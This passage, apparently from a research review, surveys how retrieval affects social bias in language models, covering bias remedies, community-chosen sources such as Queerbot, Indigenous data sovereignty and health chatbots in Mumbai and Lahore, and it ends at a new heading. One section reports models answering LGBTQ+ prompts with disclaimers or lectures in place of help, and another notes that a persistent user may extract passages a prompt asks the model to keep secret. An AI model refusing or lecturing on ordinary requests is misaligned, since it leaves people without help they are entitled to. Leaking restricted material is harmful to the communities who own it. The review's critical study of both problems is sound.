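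The main evidence that retrieval can instead reduce bias comes from Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*. They object that earlier studies used documents of only a sentence or two, whereas real systems retrieve longer passages. They gave Llama 3 8B five 250-word passages from either Wikipedia or a general web crawl, and measured how far it preferred stereotyped wording to the alternative. In one item, the model had to complete a sentence about a man experienced in rescuing either "men" or "women" in distress. The overall bias score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web text. It fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias, including religion and sexual orientation, and rose for socioeconomic status.

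Parihar and Cheng say the variety of the passages disrupted stereotyped associations. Most of the passages may also have had little to do with the test sentence and diluted it. They ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences could be noise. Still, their results are compatible with those from BBQ. A collection of stereotypes makes a model more biased, and a sample of ordinary text can make it slightly less biased.

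Asking Llama to reason step by step before answering cancelled the benefit. The score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia retrieval and 3.53 with web text retrieval, but hardly changed without retrieval. This result may not apply to current reasoning models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference to Gemini or Llama.

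### Small models and large ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, also used real text and found that the effect depended on the model. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. The table gives the share of statements each model agreed with. The retriever was Contriever.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
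| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 43.1% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 35.6% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three smallest models agree with stereotypes more often and the other four less often. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that small models cannot judge the effect of the retrieved text. But every statement in the test was a stereotype, so a model that agreed with everything would appear prejudiced. A model with one billion parameters may well start agreeing when several long passages confuse it, and a control set of harmless false statements would have shown whether it did.

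The paper's conclusion that the choice of retriever and source has little effect holds for the large models but not for the small ones. With Wikipedia as the source, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with 16.7% of the statements when the system used BM25, a keyword-matching retriever, and with 43.1% when it used Contriever.

The good results for large models are consistent with the 12-point rise in Qwen2.5 72B's gender score, because the two tests used different questions and documents. A blunt statement about a whole group is easy to recognise as a stereotype, whereas the maths question only invites one. Real web pages also contain far fewer stereotypes than a collection built from stereotypes. In the Google search experiment on national stereotypes, which also used questions that invited a guess, search made Gemini much more likely to choose the stereotyped nationality.

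### Bias from the retriever

A retriever can introduce bias even if the collection has none. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers, including recent ones from OpenAI and Qwen. One test used about 17,000 American news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. All six retrievers favoured articles that matched the political lean of the question. Some of this is just relevance, since a question about job losses from a higher minimum wage should bring up articles about job losses.

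In the second test, the team used software to add features of African American Language to 4,999 health questions written in mainstream American English, leaving the content the same. Every retriever ranked the doctor's original answer lower for the rewritten questions. Some of the rewrites were odd ("how might can that renal functions be monitored"), but the gap also appeared with real patients' questions. The same thing could happen to someone who writes in Nigerian Pidgin or a regional variety of Arabic, though the study covers only the United States.

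The retriever can also exaggerate an imbalance in the collection. In the test with Plato and Susanne Langer, about 75% of the biographies in the knowledge base were of men, but 90% of the top results were. Llama 3.1 8B chose the man 54% of the time without documents and 90% of the time with the top result in its prompt.

### Caste, religion and sexuality

BBQ is built around social divisions in the United States, and most of these studies took their categories from it or from similar American tests. The categories include religion and sexual orientation, but the evidence on sexual orientation is thin. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested two models on BBQ's sexual orientation questions using their usual retrieval collection, which has no category for the topic. Almost 89% of the retrieved sentences were gender stereotypes. The researchers report that bias rose, but on ambiguous questions GPT-3.5's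 score went only from 6.7 to 7.1, and Qwen2.5 7B's stayed at 5.2. Bias spilled over much more on questions about physical appearance, which the collection also did not cover. Qwen's score on those rose from 10.8 to 23.5.

Web pages had a clearer effect on Llama 3 8B. Without retrieval, it rejected all 55 statements about sexual orientation in the agreement test, but with web pages it agreed with eight of them. GPT-4o mini went from agreeing with nine to agreeing with ten, although retrieval lowered its agreement overall. These numbers are small and the statements reflect American stereotypes, so the results may not predict what happens when a model retrieves articles about gay people from newspapers in a country where homosexuality is a crime.

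The original BBQ does not cover caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adds it, using some questions that name a person's identity and others that only imply it through associated characteristics. On the implicit questions, caste produced the highest average bias of any category in open-weight models, at 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Newer commercial models did better but still leaned towards the stereotype, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and under-represented marginalised ones such as Valmikis.

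These scores come from ordinary prompting, without retrieval. Retrieval could make caste bias worse, because much of the writing about caste repeats the hierarchy. It could also reduce the bias, because writing by Dalits, the people whom the caste system places at the bottom, might give models information that their training data covers poorly. A simple experiment could compare a model's results on a BBQ-style caste test without retrieval, with retrieval from Indian newspaper articles, and with retrieval from Dalit writing.

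### What the remedies cost

Telling the model to be fair does not work reliably once the stereotypes are in the prompt. A two-stage prompting method cut Qwen2.5 7B's gender score from 10.0 to 0.7 without retrieval, but with stereotyped documents the score was 23.0, almost the same as without the method. Having GPT-3.5 condense the documents into a neutral summary worked better. It lowered the scores of all four models tested (GPT-3.5's fell from 14.5 to 6.4) and raised average accuracy on the BBQ questions, but it requires an extra model call for each question.

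Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala recommend further training on pairs of more and less biased answers, but their results better support using the summary. For Qwen2.5 7B, the training reduced the score from 24.0 to 21.7, while the summary reduced it to 18.3.

Zhang, Li and colleagues developed two other remedies for small models. FairFT retrains the retriever. For each stereotyped statement in the training set, the system measures the probability, *P*, that the model gives the fair answer when shown a particular document. It turns these probabilities into target shares:

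$$
Q(d)=\frac{e^{P(d)/0.1}}{\sum_{d'}e^{P(d')/0.1}}
$$

If one document gives a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, their shares are 95% and 5%. Training then moves the retriever's own weighting of the documents towards these shares, so that it ranks documents that lead to fair answers higher.

FairFilter uses the generator to check each retrieved document and reject any that could bias the answer, without changing the retriever. The generator then rechecks the rejected documents and restores those that are critical to the question. The table shows the results for web pages. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a separate test of finance, sport, music, film and general knowledge.

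| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, agreement | Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, agreement | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, agreement | Llama 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No retrieval | 2.3% | 11.2% | 33.5% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 57.1% | 11.9% | 39.6% | 19.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| FairFT | 24.2% | 11.8% | 38.6% | 19.5% | 24.7% | 21.5% |
| FairFilter | 4.4% | 11.3% | 42.6% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |

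The filter worked well for Llama 3 8B, removing all the agreement with stereotypes that retrieval had added while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, it brought both figures back almost to their levels without retrieval, perhaps because this tiny model rejected nearly everything. Mistral did slightly worse with the filter, and GPT-4o mini also agreed with more stereotypes with it (25.6%) than without it (22.6%). The filter depends on the model's ability to spot prejudice, and its instructions list race, gender, religion, age, nationality and sexual orientation but not caste. A model that tends to agree with caste stereotypes seems a poor choice to screen documents for them.

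Zhao and colleagues try to balance the documents instead of judging each one. They label every document by group, then measure how strongly the document in each position of the prompt affects the model's choices. In their formula, the bias of the answers is roughly

$$
R=L+\sum_{p}w_pE_p
$$

where *L* is the model's own lean, *w<sub>p</sub>* is the influence of position *p*, and *E<sub>p</sub>* runs from −1, if the documents in that position are always about men, to 1, if they are always about women. Suppose *L* is −0.1 and two positions have influences of 0.5 and 0.3. If 90% of the documents in both positions are about men, each *E* is −0.8 and *R* is −0.74. To bring *R* to zero, each *E* has to be 0.125, which means that about 56% of the documents should be about women. The algorithm, called FARO, looks for the most relevant set of documents that keeps the predicted *R* within 0.1 of zero.

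Across four models and different numbers of documents, the gender bias of the answers fell from between 0.42 and 0.80 to between 0.02 and 0.25. On a scale where the least relevant candidates score 0% and the most relevant score 100%, the selected documents scored 83% to 99%. Relevance was measured by the retriever's similarity score, so the actual loss in answer quality could be larger or smaller. Relevance generally dropped more for gender than for politics, because the knowledge base had fewer biographies of women. The method requires exactly two groups and questions for which an even split is fair. It would not suit a question about which communities in a town face discrimination, because an even split would give a false picture.

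### Does a filter remove accounts of discrimination?

FairFilter's instructions define fairness as avoiding content that "contains bias, discrimination, or unfair treatment". A Dalit woman's account of landlords refusing to rent to her contains all three, and it may quote the landlords. The instructions do not distinguish between describing discrimination and practising it, so a model that followed them literally would reject her account.

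The second step might restore the account if a user asks what Dalits experience when they look for a flat in Pune, since it is plainly relevant to that question. But if the user asks only for advice on renting in Pune, the model could easily classify the account as not critical, and the answer would then leave out something that a Dalit tenant needs to know.

Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test for this. Their accuracy questions cover subjects such as film and finance, so a system could lose every first-hand account of discrimination and still get the same score. Neutral summaries carry a similar risk, because the summariser is instructed to leave out subjective wording, which could include a person's account of being humiliated.

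Labelling a passage might do less damage than deleting it. A note above the passage could explain that a tenant is reporting what landlords said to her, which would keep the information and make it harder to mistake the landlords' opinions for facts. Researchers could compare the two approaches by writing pairs of documents that contain the same insult, one by the person who received it and one by someone who meant it. A good filter would reject only the document whose author meant the insult.

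## What changes when a marginalised community chooses the sources?

A filter can keep or reject a Dalit tenant's account of discrimination only if somebody has recorded it. When members of a marginalised group choose the documents, they can add accounts and words that other collections lack. In the most detailed study so far, LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan liked Queerbot, a chatbot that drew on such a collection. However, the study had no comparison to show how much the documents contributed. Control over a collection is also dangerous, above all where a record of who is gay or transgender could get someone hurt.

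### Gaps in the record

Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that many languages have no standard spelling or no written form, and that few recordings exist of many others. If a grandmother explains a mourning custom aloud in such a language, a retriever has no record of it to find. Men, city dwellers and people with more money and schooling are also more likely to have internet access, so what a community puts online may leave out many of its members.

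Plenty has been written about other groups, but much of it by outsiders. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) collected 417 public research articles and reports on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, on subjects such as wildlife genetics and pollutants in traditional food. A chatbot using these documents could explain what scientists measured in Inuit communities. It would probably have less information on why muskoxen matter to the people there, which Inuit participants explained to the researchers in person.

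An outsider's record can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. The answer was that Hawaiians welcomed Cook at first, tensions grew, and the visit ended with his death in 1779. These statements are accurate, but the answer left out that Cook had tried to kidnap the ruling chief, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, and that the crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians.

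Platforms sometimes remove what a community has written about itself. Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content also removed many posts about gender transition, according to *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024).

### Words the system misreads

A retriever may have trouble finding a document in the collection because of its vocabulary. In Taiwan, the Mandarin word *tongzhi* means "comrade" and is also an everyday word for gay people. A retriever that handled only the first meaning well might return a history of the Communist Party in response to a question about *tongzhi* bookshops.

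In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) studied this problem in English. They listed 118 queer terms and searched 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang site, for sentences containing them. Of the 3,184 sentences they found, 58% used the term in an unrelated sense, often because it was a common word such as "bear", "tea" or "drag". A simple keyword search of general web text would return similar false matches.

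They then asked models to define the terms and checked 50 answers per model for each type of prompt. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. When the prompt also identified the term as queer slang and included an example sentence, Claude was right 100% of the time and Llama 90%, with the rest of Llama's answers partly right. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both worked it out from a sentence.

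This is encouraging for retrieval, since a community glossary could supply that kind of context. But the retriever still has to find the glossary entry, and Denitto and Savoldi tested only the models that write answers. The embedding models used for retrieval are usually much smaller, so they may represent slang less well. Some definitions also left out things a community member would mention, such as a term's origin among Black or Latino queer people, or that it can be offensive when outsiders use it.

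One of the study's main sources for terms and definitions, a community website called Lexicon Library.LGBT, closed in July 2026. The pages the study cites survive in the Internet Archive. A chatbot that searched the live site instead of keeping copies would have lost access to them when the site closed.

### Having no words for one's own experience

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term hermeneutical injustice for the harm people suffer when they cannot make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because society has shut them out of forming the concepts they would need. This harm goes beyond missing information. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. Before American women coined that term in the 1970s, a woman who left her job because of it had no accepted name for what her boss had done.

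*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes Queerbot, which was built around this idea. In May 2019, Taiwan became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, but six months earlier its voters had rejected both recognising same-sex marriage in the Civil Code and LGBTQ-inclusive teaching in schools.

In March 2025, the team interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people aged 21 to 24 about their lives on social media. One woman had felt affection for female classmates since primary school but had no word for it until she found lesbian communities online. Eight of the ten said they looked through the comments on hostile posts for someone who had objected. This sometimes comforted them, but the comments could also be worse than the post. An asexual participant rarely found a supportive comment, because most people online assume that everyone wants romance and sex.

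Chen and colleagues conclude that the community had useful ideas and stories, and that the main problem was reaching them when they were needed. Retrieval suits that problem well, but it could do little for someone whose experience nobody has yet put into words.

### How Queerbot works

Eight people, two of whom had given interviews, took part in three design workshops in July 2025. They wanted a chatbot that described them in sentences instead of fixed categories and let them see and edit what it stored. They also wanted help with hostile posts, because they were tired of explaining themselves. One person imagined the chatbot as a "digital gravestone" that would keep answering questions after their death.

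The finished system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and four data stores.

| Data store | Contents | When it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User knowledge | Short statements about the user's identity, preferences, opinions and values | Always, as a complete list |
| Social experiences | Summaries of past conversations, which other users can receive if the owner agrees | When relevant |
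| Hermeneutical resources | Excerpts from books, films, websites and community pages | When relevant |
| Hermeneutical corpus | Full texts of gender theory and articles by local LGBTQ+ writers | When relevant |

Each statement about the user starts with a confidence score of 2. After a conversation, a second program raises or lowers the scores, adds new statements, and deletes any whose score reaches 0. For example, the program deletes the statement that a user prefers the label "bisexual" if the user's later remarks twice lead it to lower the score by one.

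Users choose among four modes. In getting-to-know-you mode, the chatbot asks questions to fill gaps in the profile. In support mode, which is for hurtful posts, it acknowledges the user's feelings, passes on similar experiences from other people and suggests communities, books or films. Discussion mode uses theory and community articles to explain a difficult issue. In ally mode, the chatbot drafts several replies in different tones to a hostile or ignorant post.

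The participants contributed much of the material. Before each evaluation session, they sent in journal entries, old social media posts and community resources, which the researchers added alongside academic and professional texts. One of the team's design goals was for the community to vet the material, but the paper does not describe a procedure for this or specify who could reject a text.

### What the evaluators liked and disliked

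Eleven new participants, aged 19 to 31, tried Queerbot in five workshops. They pasted in real social media posts, with the names changed, and discussed the answers.

Several participants preferred the chatbot's long descriptions of them to a label. One said the chatbot gave them an issue to think through when it brought up misogyny in a conversation about an unpleasant encounter. Others liked being able to check an argument about surrogacy or gender-neutral toilets against published work before posting it. In ally mode, one test post came from a man who wondered whether his fiancée, who had told him she was asexual, was using this as an excuse for not finding him attractive. One participant thought he needed both emotional support and accurate information, and saw the chatbot as a way to give him both. Another valued the choice of tones because a reply "doesn't have to be friendly to be educational".

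Participants gave the strongest praise to material from other people. They were glad to find practical advice on matters such as medical appointments, and local groups that social media had hidden from them. One was reassured to learn that somebody had already taken the path he was considering.

The chatbot's own sympathy impressed them less. One found it "a little hollow compared to real people". Some wanted it to advise them when a hostile post wasn't worth answering, and several wanted texts from other countries and periods so they could compare Taiwan's ideas about family and gender with others. There was also concern that people still unsure of their identity might not be able to question what a chatbot tells them.

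### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues write that Queerbot "fosters hermeneutical autonomy", meaning people's ability to find and use the concepts they need to describe their own lives. The workshops support only the weaker claim that eleven people found it helpful in a session of about an hour and a half. The researchers ran the sessions themselves, and participants put their comments on a poster the whole group could see, so some may have hesitated to disagree.

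The study also had no baseline without retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash could probably have explained asexuality or brought up misogyny without any documents, and the instructions for each mode may account for much of the warmth participants noticed. Only a few of the features they praised clearly depended on the collection, mainly the experiences of other participants.

A better test would give people answers from three versions of Queerbot without telling them which was which. One version would have no documents, another would use pages from an ordinary web search, and the third would use the community's collection. The difference between the last two would show what the community's choice of sources adds. I expect this difference to be largest for questions about local groups and personal experiences, and small for definitions.

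### When the model's caution replaces an answer

Good sources may not help if the model's safety training makes it refuse or lecture. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, on social media posts and questions that varied in how far they assumed everyone was heterosexual or fitted traditional gender roles. A classifier rated the emotions in the replies. Guarded or corrective answers were more common when the prompt made such assumptions. When asked whether transgender people would be the same people if society reversed gender roles, Llama 2 began with a disclaimer that it was an AI and could not endorse discrimination.

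This could be a problem for ally mode, because its users paste in posts that tend to trigger cautious replies. A retrieved account of abuse that quotes the abuser could have the same effect. Chen and colleagues don't mention this happening with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may handle such posts better than the models Tint tested.

Tint also reports that queer slang drew more negative and less approving replies from every model. The evidence for this is weaker. Tint turned 57 slang terms into vectors and measured how far each question's vector, *t*, was from the group:

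$$
F(t)=\sqrt{(t-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(t-\mu)}
$$

Here *μ* is the average of the slang vectors and Σ describes how they vary. A low *F* means a question is close to the slang. But Tint chose 500 pairs of questions at random from Quora, and most of them probably contained no queer slang. The formula also needs Σ to have an inverse, which requires more slang terms than there are numbers in each vector, 384 for this embedding model. Tint used 57 terms and does not explain how *F* could still be calculated.

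Tint suggests, but did not test, that guardrails may restrict queer people's own language the most, including reclaimed slurs. This is plausible because even human readers struggle to tell a reclaimed slur from an insult without knowing who wrote it. Denitto and Savoldi excluded ambiguous sentences for that reason. A community collection could record each author's relationship to the group alongside the text, and the prompt could include that information.

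Documents also cannot remove every prejudice in the generator. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found stereotyped portrayals of these groups in models' creative writing, even though the models had not been given stereotyped documents.

### Why LGBTQ+ people use chatbots, and why some don't

People who already have good support may have little need for a community chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on mental health, relationships, and gender or sexual health. Many preferred friends, partners or doctors. Those who turned to a chatbot often had nobody else to ask or could not afford a therapist. A lesbian in a religious rural area, who was wondering whether she was non-binary, thought a chatbot would judge her less than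 her neighbours would.

Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot, though the plausible range ran from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. Only a third of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83% of non-LGBTQ+ respondents.

Some of the respondents' objections were about quality: generic advice, invented facts and a tendency to agree with the user. In interviews with 18 LGBTQ+ people, Ma and colleagues had heard similar complaints about an earlier generation of chatbots, including that advice to come out to unsupportive parents could have put the user in danger. Retrieving accounts from local people who had faced the same choice might improve such advice.

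Better documents would not resolve the objections about privacy. One transgender man generally felt positive about using chatbots but avoided mentioning his gender to them because he feared that the government might be tracking transgender people. Another respondent had confided in a chatbot because he was still in the closet. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the people who most value a chatbot as a refuge also have the most to lose if their conversations leak.

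The sample came from a paid online survey platform, so it probably leaves out many people who avoid technology. With 28 respondents in the United States and 12 in South Africa, it is also too small to compare countries with different laws.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous peoples have gone further than most groups in defining what control over their records should mean. Indigenous data sovereignty is their right to govern how others collect, access and use data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles (Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics). Roughly, the data should benefit the community, the community should decide how others use it, those who use it should be accountable for how they do so, and the community's rights and wellbeing should come first.

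These are principles for people, and someone who builds a knowledge base has to turn them into rules for documents.

Consent is harder than it looks. A person may agree to let a researcher publish a story without agreeing to have a chatbot retell it, and Smart and colleagues note that some communities regard their language as a whole as something they own together. One speaker's signature may then not be enough. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, refused corporate offers to buy its recordings and wrote a "Kaitiakitanga licence" to govern the use of its language data. (*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship.)

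Some knowledge is only for certain people, such as members of a family or those who have taken part in a ceremony. The system should check this before it searches. For a question *q* from user *u*, the retriever should rank only the documents in

$$
D_u=\{d\in D : u\in A(d)\}
$$

where *D* is the whole collection and *A(d)* is the set of people who may read document *d*. If the retriever instead searches everything and the prompt tells the model to keep some passages secret, a persistent user may get them out. For sacred knowledge, the safest rule is to leave it out altogether. Azin and colleagues avoided undocumented and sacred material by using only published literature.

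Retrieval's clearest advantage over training is that it makes it easier for a community to withdraw its material. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data extracted from its dictionaries without permission. The owner of a knowledge base can comply by deleting the document and its chunks, vectors and any summaries, but nobody can reliably remove a dictionary from a model already trained on it. If the generator belongs to a company, however, the system sends every retrieved passage to that company's servers in a prompt, so the community also needs a contract that forbids the company from keeping the passages or training on them.

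Attribution may need to name people as well as link to a source. Azin and colleagues' Inuit partners wanted credit for Elders who develop new words in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. In four workshops on Oʻahu, 22 public school teachers asked Zhao and colleagues for tools that would trace the genealogy of a source, because Hawaiian culture places great weight on how knowledge has passed from person to person. To meet that request, a citation to a website would have to name the person who told the story and the person they had learned it from, so the knowledge base would need to store that chain with each passage.

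*IKTRACE* shows how slow this work is. The team and its Inuit partners already had a relationship more than a decade old, yet they spent almost two years after their first workshop refining a list of topics. So far, only researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities have checked the system's output. They judged 78% of 105 sampled passages useful to communities, but community members should get to judge that themselves.

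### Who decides for a divided community?

The Inuit partners in *IKTRACE* included an established heritage society, and Indigenous peoples have recognised rights over their own affairs. LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan have no equivalent body. A lesbian group that excludes transgender women and a transgender group would disagree about which articles belong in Queerbot, and neither has authority over the other.

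Most of Queerbot's participants were university students in northern Taiwan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its collection may favour common experiences over rarer ones, and that Indigenous LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan may face different problems from those shaped by Confucian family values. An Indigenous LGBTQ+ person belongs to two communities that might make different choices about the same document. If a council of elders controlled the collection and disapproved of homosexuality, it could use its "authority to control" to remove gay members' accounts.

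Chen and colleagues recommend agreeing on a few minimum standards instead of official definitions. This seems sensible, provided the collection also keeps rival accounts and labels each with its author's position. Some exclusions are still necessary. *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ+ advocacy organisation GLAAD, includes a case study on AI and misinformation about conversion "therapy", and a community could reasonably exclude pages that promote the practice. Removing accounts by people who regret a gender transition would be much harder to justify, because those accounts may matter to a reader in the same position.

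### Who does the work?

One of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed compared arguing about asexuality online to giving free lessons to people who don't care. A shared collection could spare people some of this work, since they could reuse a good explanation in many conversations. But somebody would have to keep writing and checking the explanations, and keep hostile contributors out.

Design workshop participants received NT$300, about 10 US dollars, for a session of roughly 100 minutes, which would not cover years of maintenance. The teachers in Hawai'i already lacked the time to check AI-generated lessons, so a tool that relied on their unpaid corrections could easily add to their workload. If a company earns money from a chatbot that uses a community's collection, paying the people who maintain the collection would be a straightforward way to honour "collective benefit".

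### Identity data where an identity is punished

Queerbot's profile is useful because it is personal, but that also makes it dangerous. Every prompt the system sends to Google's servers includes the complete list of statements about the user's identity and opinions. In Taiwan, a leak could out a user to their family, and in a country that imprisons people for homosexuality, the list could be used as evidence in court.

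Sharing experiences carries a further risk, because removing a name may not hide a person. If *N* people live in a city and each detail in a story applies to a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of them, the expected number of people who fit is

$$
N\times p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n
$$

as long as the details are unrelated. Suppose a story from a city of 200,000 adults mentions that the writer is transgender (1 in 200), a nurse (1 in 100) and in their late twenties (1 in 10). Then about one person fits, and colleagues could probably guess who. The story may also expose a partner or friend who never agreed to appear in it.

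A community can avoid much of this risk by running an open model on its own server or on users' devices, and by deleting conversations when they end. It can also make the details of a story less specific before sharing it, although this could hide what some users are looking for, such as a transgender nurse who wants to hear from another transgender nurse. Queerbot's library of books, articles and local groups would still work without stored profiles, and testing it with and without them would show whether they improve the answers enough to justify the risk.

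## How do retrieval-based health chatbots handle stigma and restrictive local norms?

Leaked conversations can also endanger women who ask about sex or contraception when their relatives expect them not to. Charities and universities in South Asia have nevertheless built retrieval chatbots for such questions, because many women have nobody they can safely ask. The two best-studied chatbots, in Mumbai and Lahore, gave mostly sound medical answers in a friendly tone. Both sometimes misunderstood indirect questions, and the Mumbai one offered little help when the user's problem was her family.

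### Myna Bolo in Mumbai

The Myna Mahila Foundation, a charity that has worked on sexual and reproductive health in Mumbai since 2016, built a chatbot called Myna Bolo for women in a poor migrant community. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2,118 questions and answers from late December 2023 to mid-March 2024. One of its authors works for Myna.

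Women wrote to the chatbot in Hinglish, which is Hindi in Roman letters mixed with English. A language model first corrected the spelling and grammar of each question and translated it into English. The retriever then searched Myna's medical documents, which were also in English. A preview version of GPT-4 generated the answer, prompted to respond as a female Indian gynaecologist with over 25 years' experience, to be kind, and not to prescribe medicines. Finally, another program replaced medical terms with the words local women use, using a dictionary that Myna kept updating. Answers averaged 123 words, and users could press a button to hear them.

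Myna recruited and paid the women in the study to write questions and test the chatbot. Staff taught them about subjects such as family planning beforehand and sometimes helped them phrase a question. The study lists 18 of these women, all of them married, who were Hindu, Muslim or Buddhist. This kind of testing is a good way to find out what women might ask, but it can't show how many would use the chatbot without being paid.

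Nearly 1,900 of the questions arrived between 6 am and noon. Deva and colleagues suggest that women had more privacy before their families woke up or after they had left for the day. However, some of the testing took place at Myna's centres, whose opening hours could also explain the pattern.

Contraception was the most common subject, with 657 questions. By type, 577 questions were requests for basic facts, such as what a condom is, and 504 were requests for advice. Another 137 contained a misconception, for example that ginger juice causes an abortion, and 68 were about social norms.

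### What it understood and what it missed

The chatbot handled several sensitive questions well. When a woman asked what to do if her religion forbids surgery, it listed contraceptives that need no operation and suggested talking to a doctor and a religious leader, without disputing her belief. When asked why men don't have vasectomies, it mentioned fear and social pressure, and corrected the idea that the operation makes a man less masculine. It also did not endorse supposed methods of conceiving a son.

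The chatbot did worse when a question contained medical words but did not ask for medical information. One newly married user wrote that she did not want a child yet but her family was pressing her to have one. She asked how to deal with her family, and the chatbot replied with methods of preventing pregnancy. Deva and colleagues recommend adding advice on family dynamics to the knowledge base, so the retriever probably had little besides medical material to search.

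Leaving the family out is a serious gap because relatives often control whether a woman can act on medical advice. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) quotes a community health worker in rural India: "If the husband agrees, then the whole family becomes easy to work with."

Other mistakes came from the wording of questions. A user asked whether condoms cause HIV, and the answer began, "Yes, it is important to use a condom every time you have sex". The advice was right, but a worried reader could take the "yes" to mean that condoms cause HIV. Another user asked how important one's job is for family planning. The translation step turned "one's job" into "your job", so the chatbot, in its role as a gynaecologist, described the importance of its own work.

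When a user asked whether she could plan a family without money, the chatbot assured her that she could but named no free or low-cost service. Users also disliked being sent to a doctor, since many had turned to the chatbot because they had no doctor to ask. Myna responded by adding remote consultations with its own doctors.

The researchers found these problems by reading the logs and the messages that Myna's doctors and developers had sent one another. The women consistently rated the answers highly and never used the comment box, perhaps because Myna employed them, so their ratings would not have revealed the mistakes.

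### A menstrual health chatbot in Lahore

In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot about menstruation for college women in Pakistan, where the national curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health. They collected 47 questions and myths from workshops with 30 students and from a gynaecologist's list of common questions. Some students had heard that bathing reduces menstrual flow, or that using pads causes problems in married life. The gynaecologist answered every question, and these question-answer pairs became the knowledge base.

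The team put the chatbot on WhatsApp because Pakistani phone companies sell cheap data packages that cover it but not general web browsing. GPT-4o generated the replies. Because it had tended to switch languages, a small classifier detected whether each message was in English or Urdu. Most students wrote in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), often mixed with English words.

Seven students tried the chatbot for a week. Nobody found a harmful answer, but replies were slow and users could not tell whether their messages had arrived. The team made the server faster and added read receipts. It also changed the retrieval:

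- The team rewrote each stored question several times in English and Roman Urdu, so that a user's wording had more chances to match.
- Each chunk now held exactly one question and its answer, which kept unrelated advice out of the prompt.
- The retriever combined keyword matching with a comparison of vectors. This helped with short or misspelt questions while still catching exact medical terms.

Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 then used the chatbot for two weeks, exchanging 403 messages with it. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and saw no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers. Several women used the chatbot to test what relatives had told them. When the chatbot told one woman that pads were hygienic, she replied that most people say they cause infections. It explained that the risk comes from not changing them. Another woman took medicine for period pain for the first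 time, although she chose a medicine she already knew.

The women also asked about sperm, menopause and urinary infections, none of which appear among the 47 questions. GPT-4o presumably answered these from its training, so the gynaecologist's answers can't account for all the good results, and the chatbot had less protection against errors on these subjects than its design suggests.

One failure involved *taseer*, the belief that foods and medicines have a "hot" or "cold" nature that affects the body. A user asked whether her dental medicine was causing bleeding because it was "warm". The chatbot thought she meant temperature, denied that medicines are warm, and repeated its point about side effects. A better answer would have acknowledged *taseer* before explaining which drugs can affect bleeding. Shahnawaz and colleagues recommend reading the logs with clinicians to find such gaps, and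 adding explanations that connect *taseer* with medical knowledge.

### When patients' words are not in the documents

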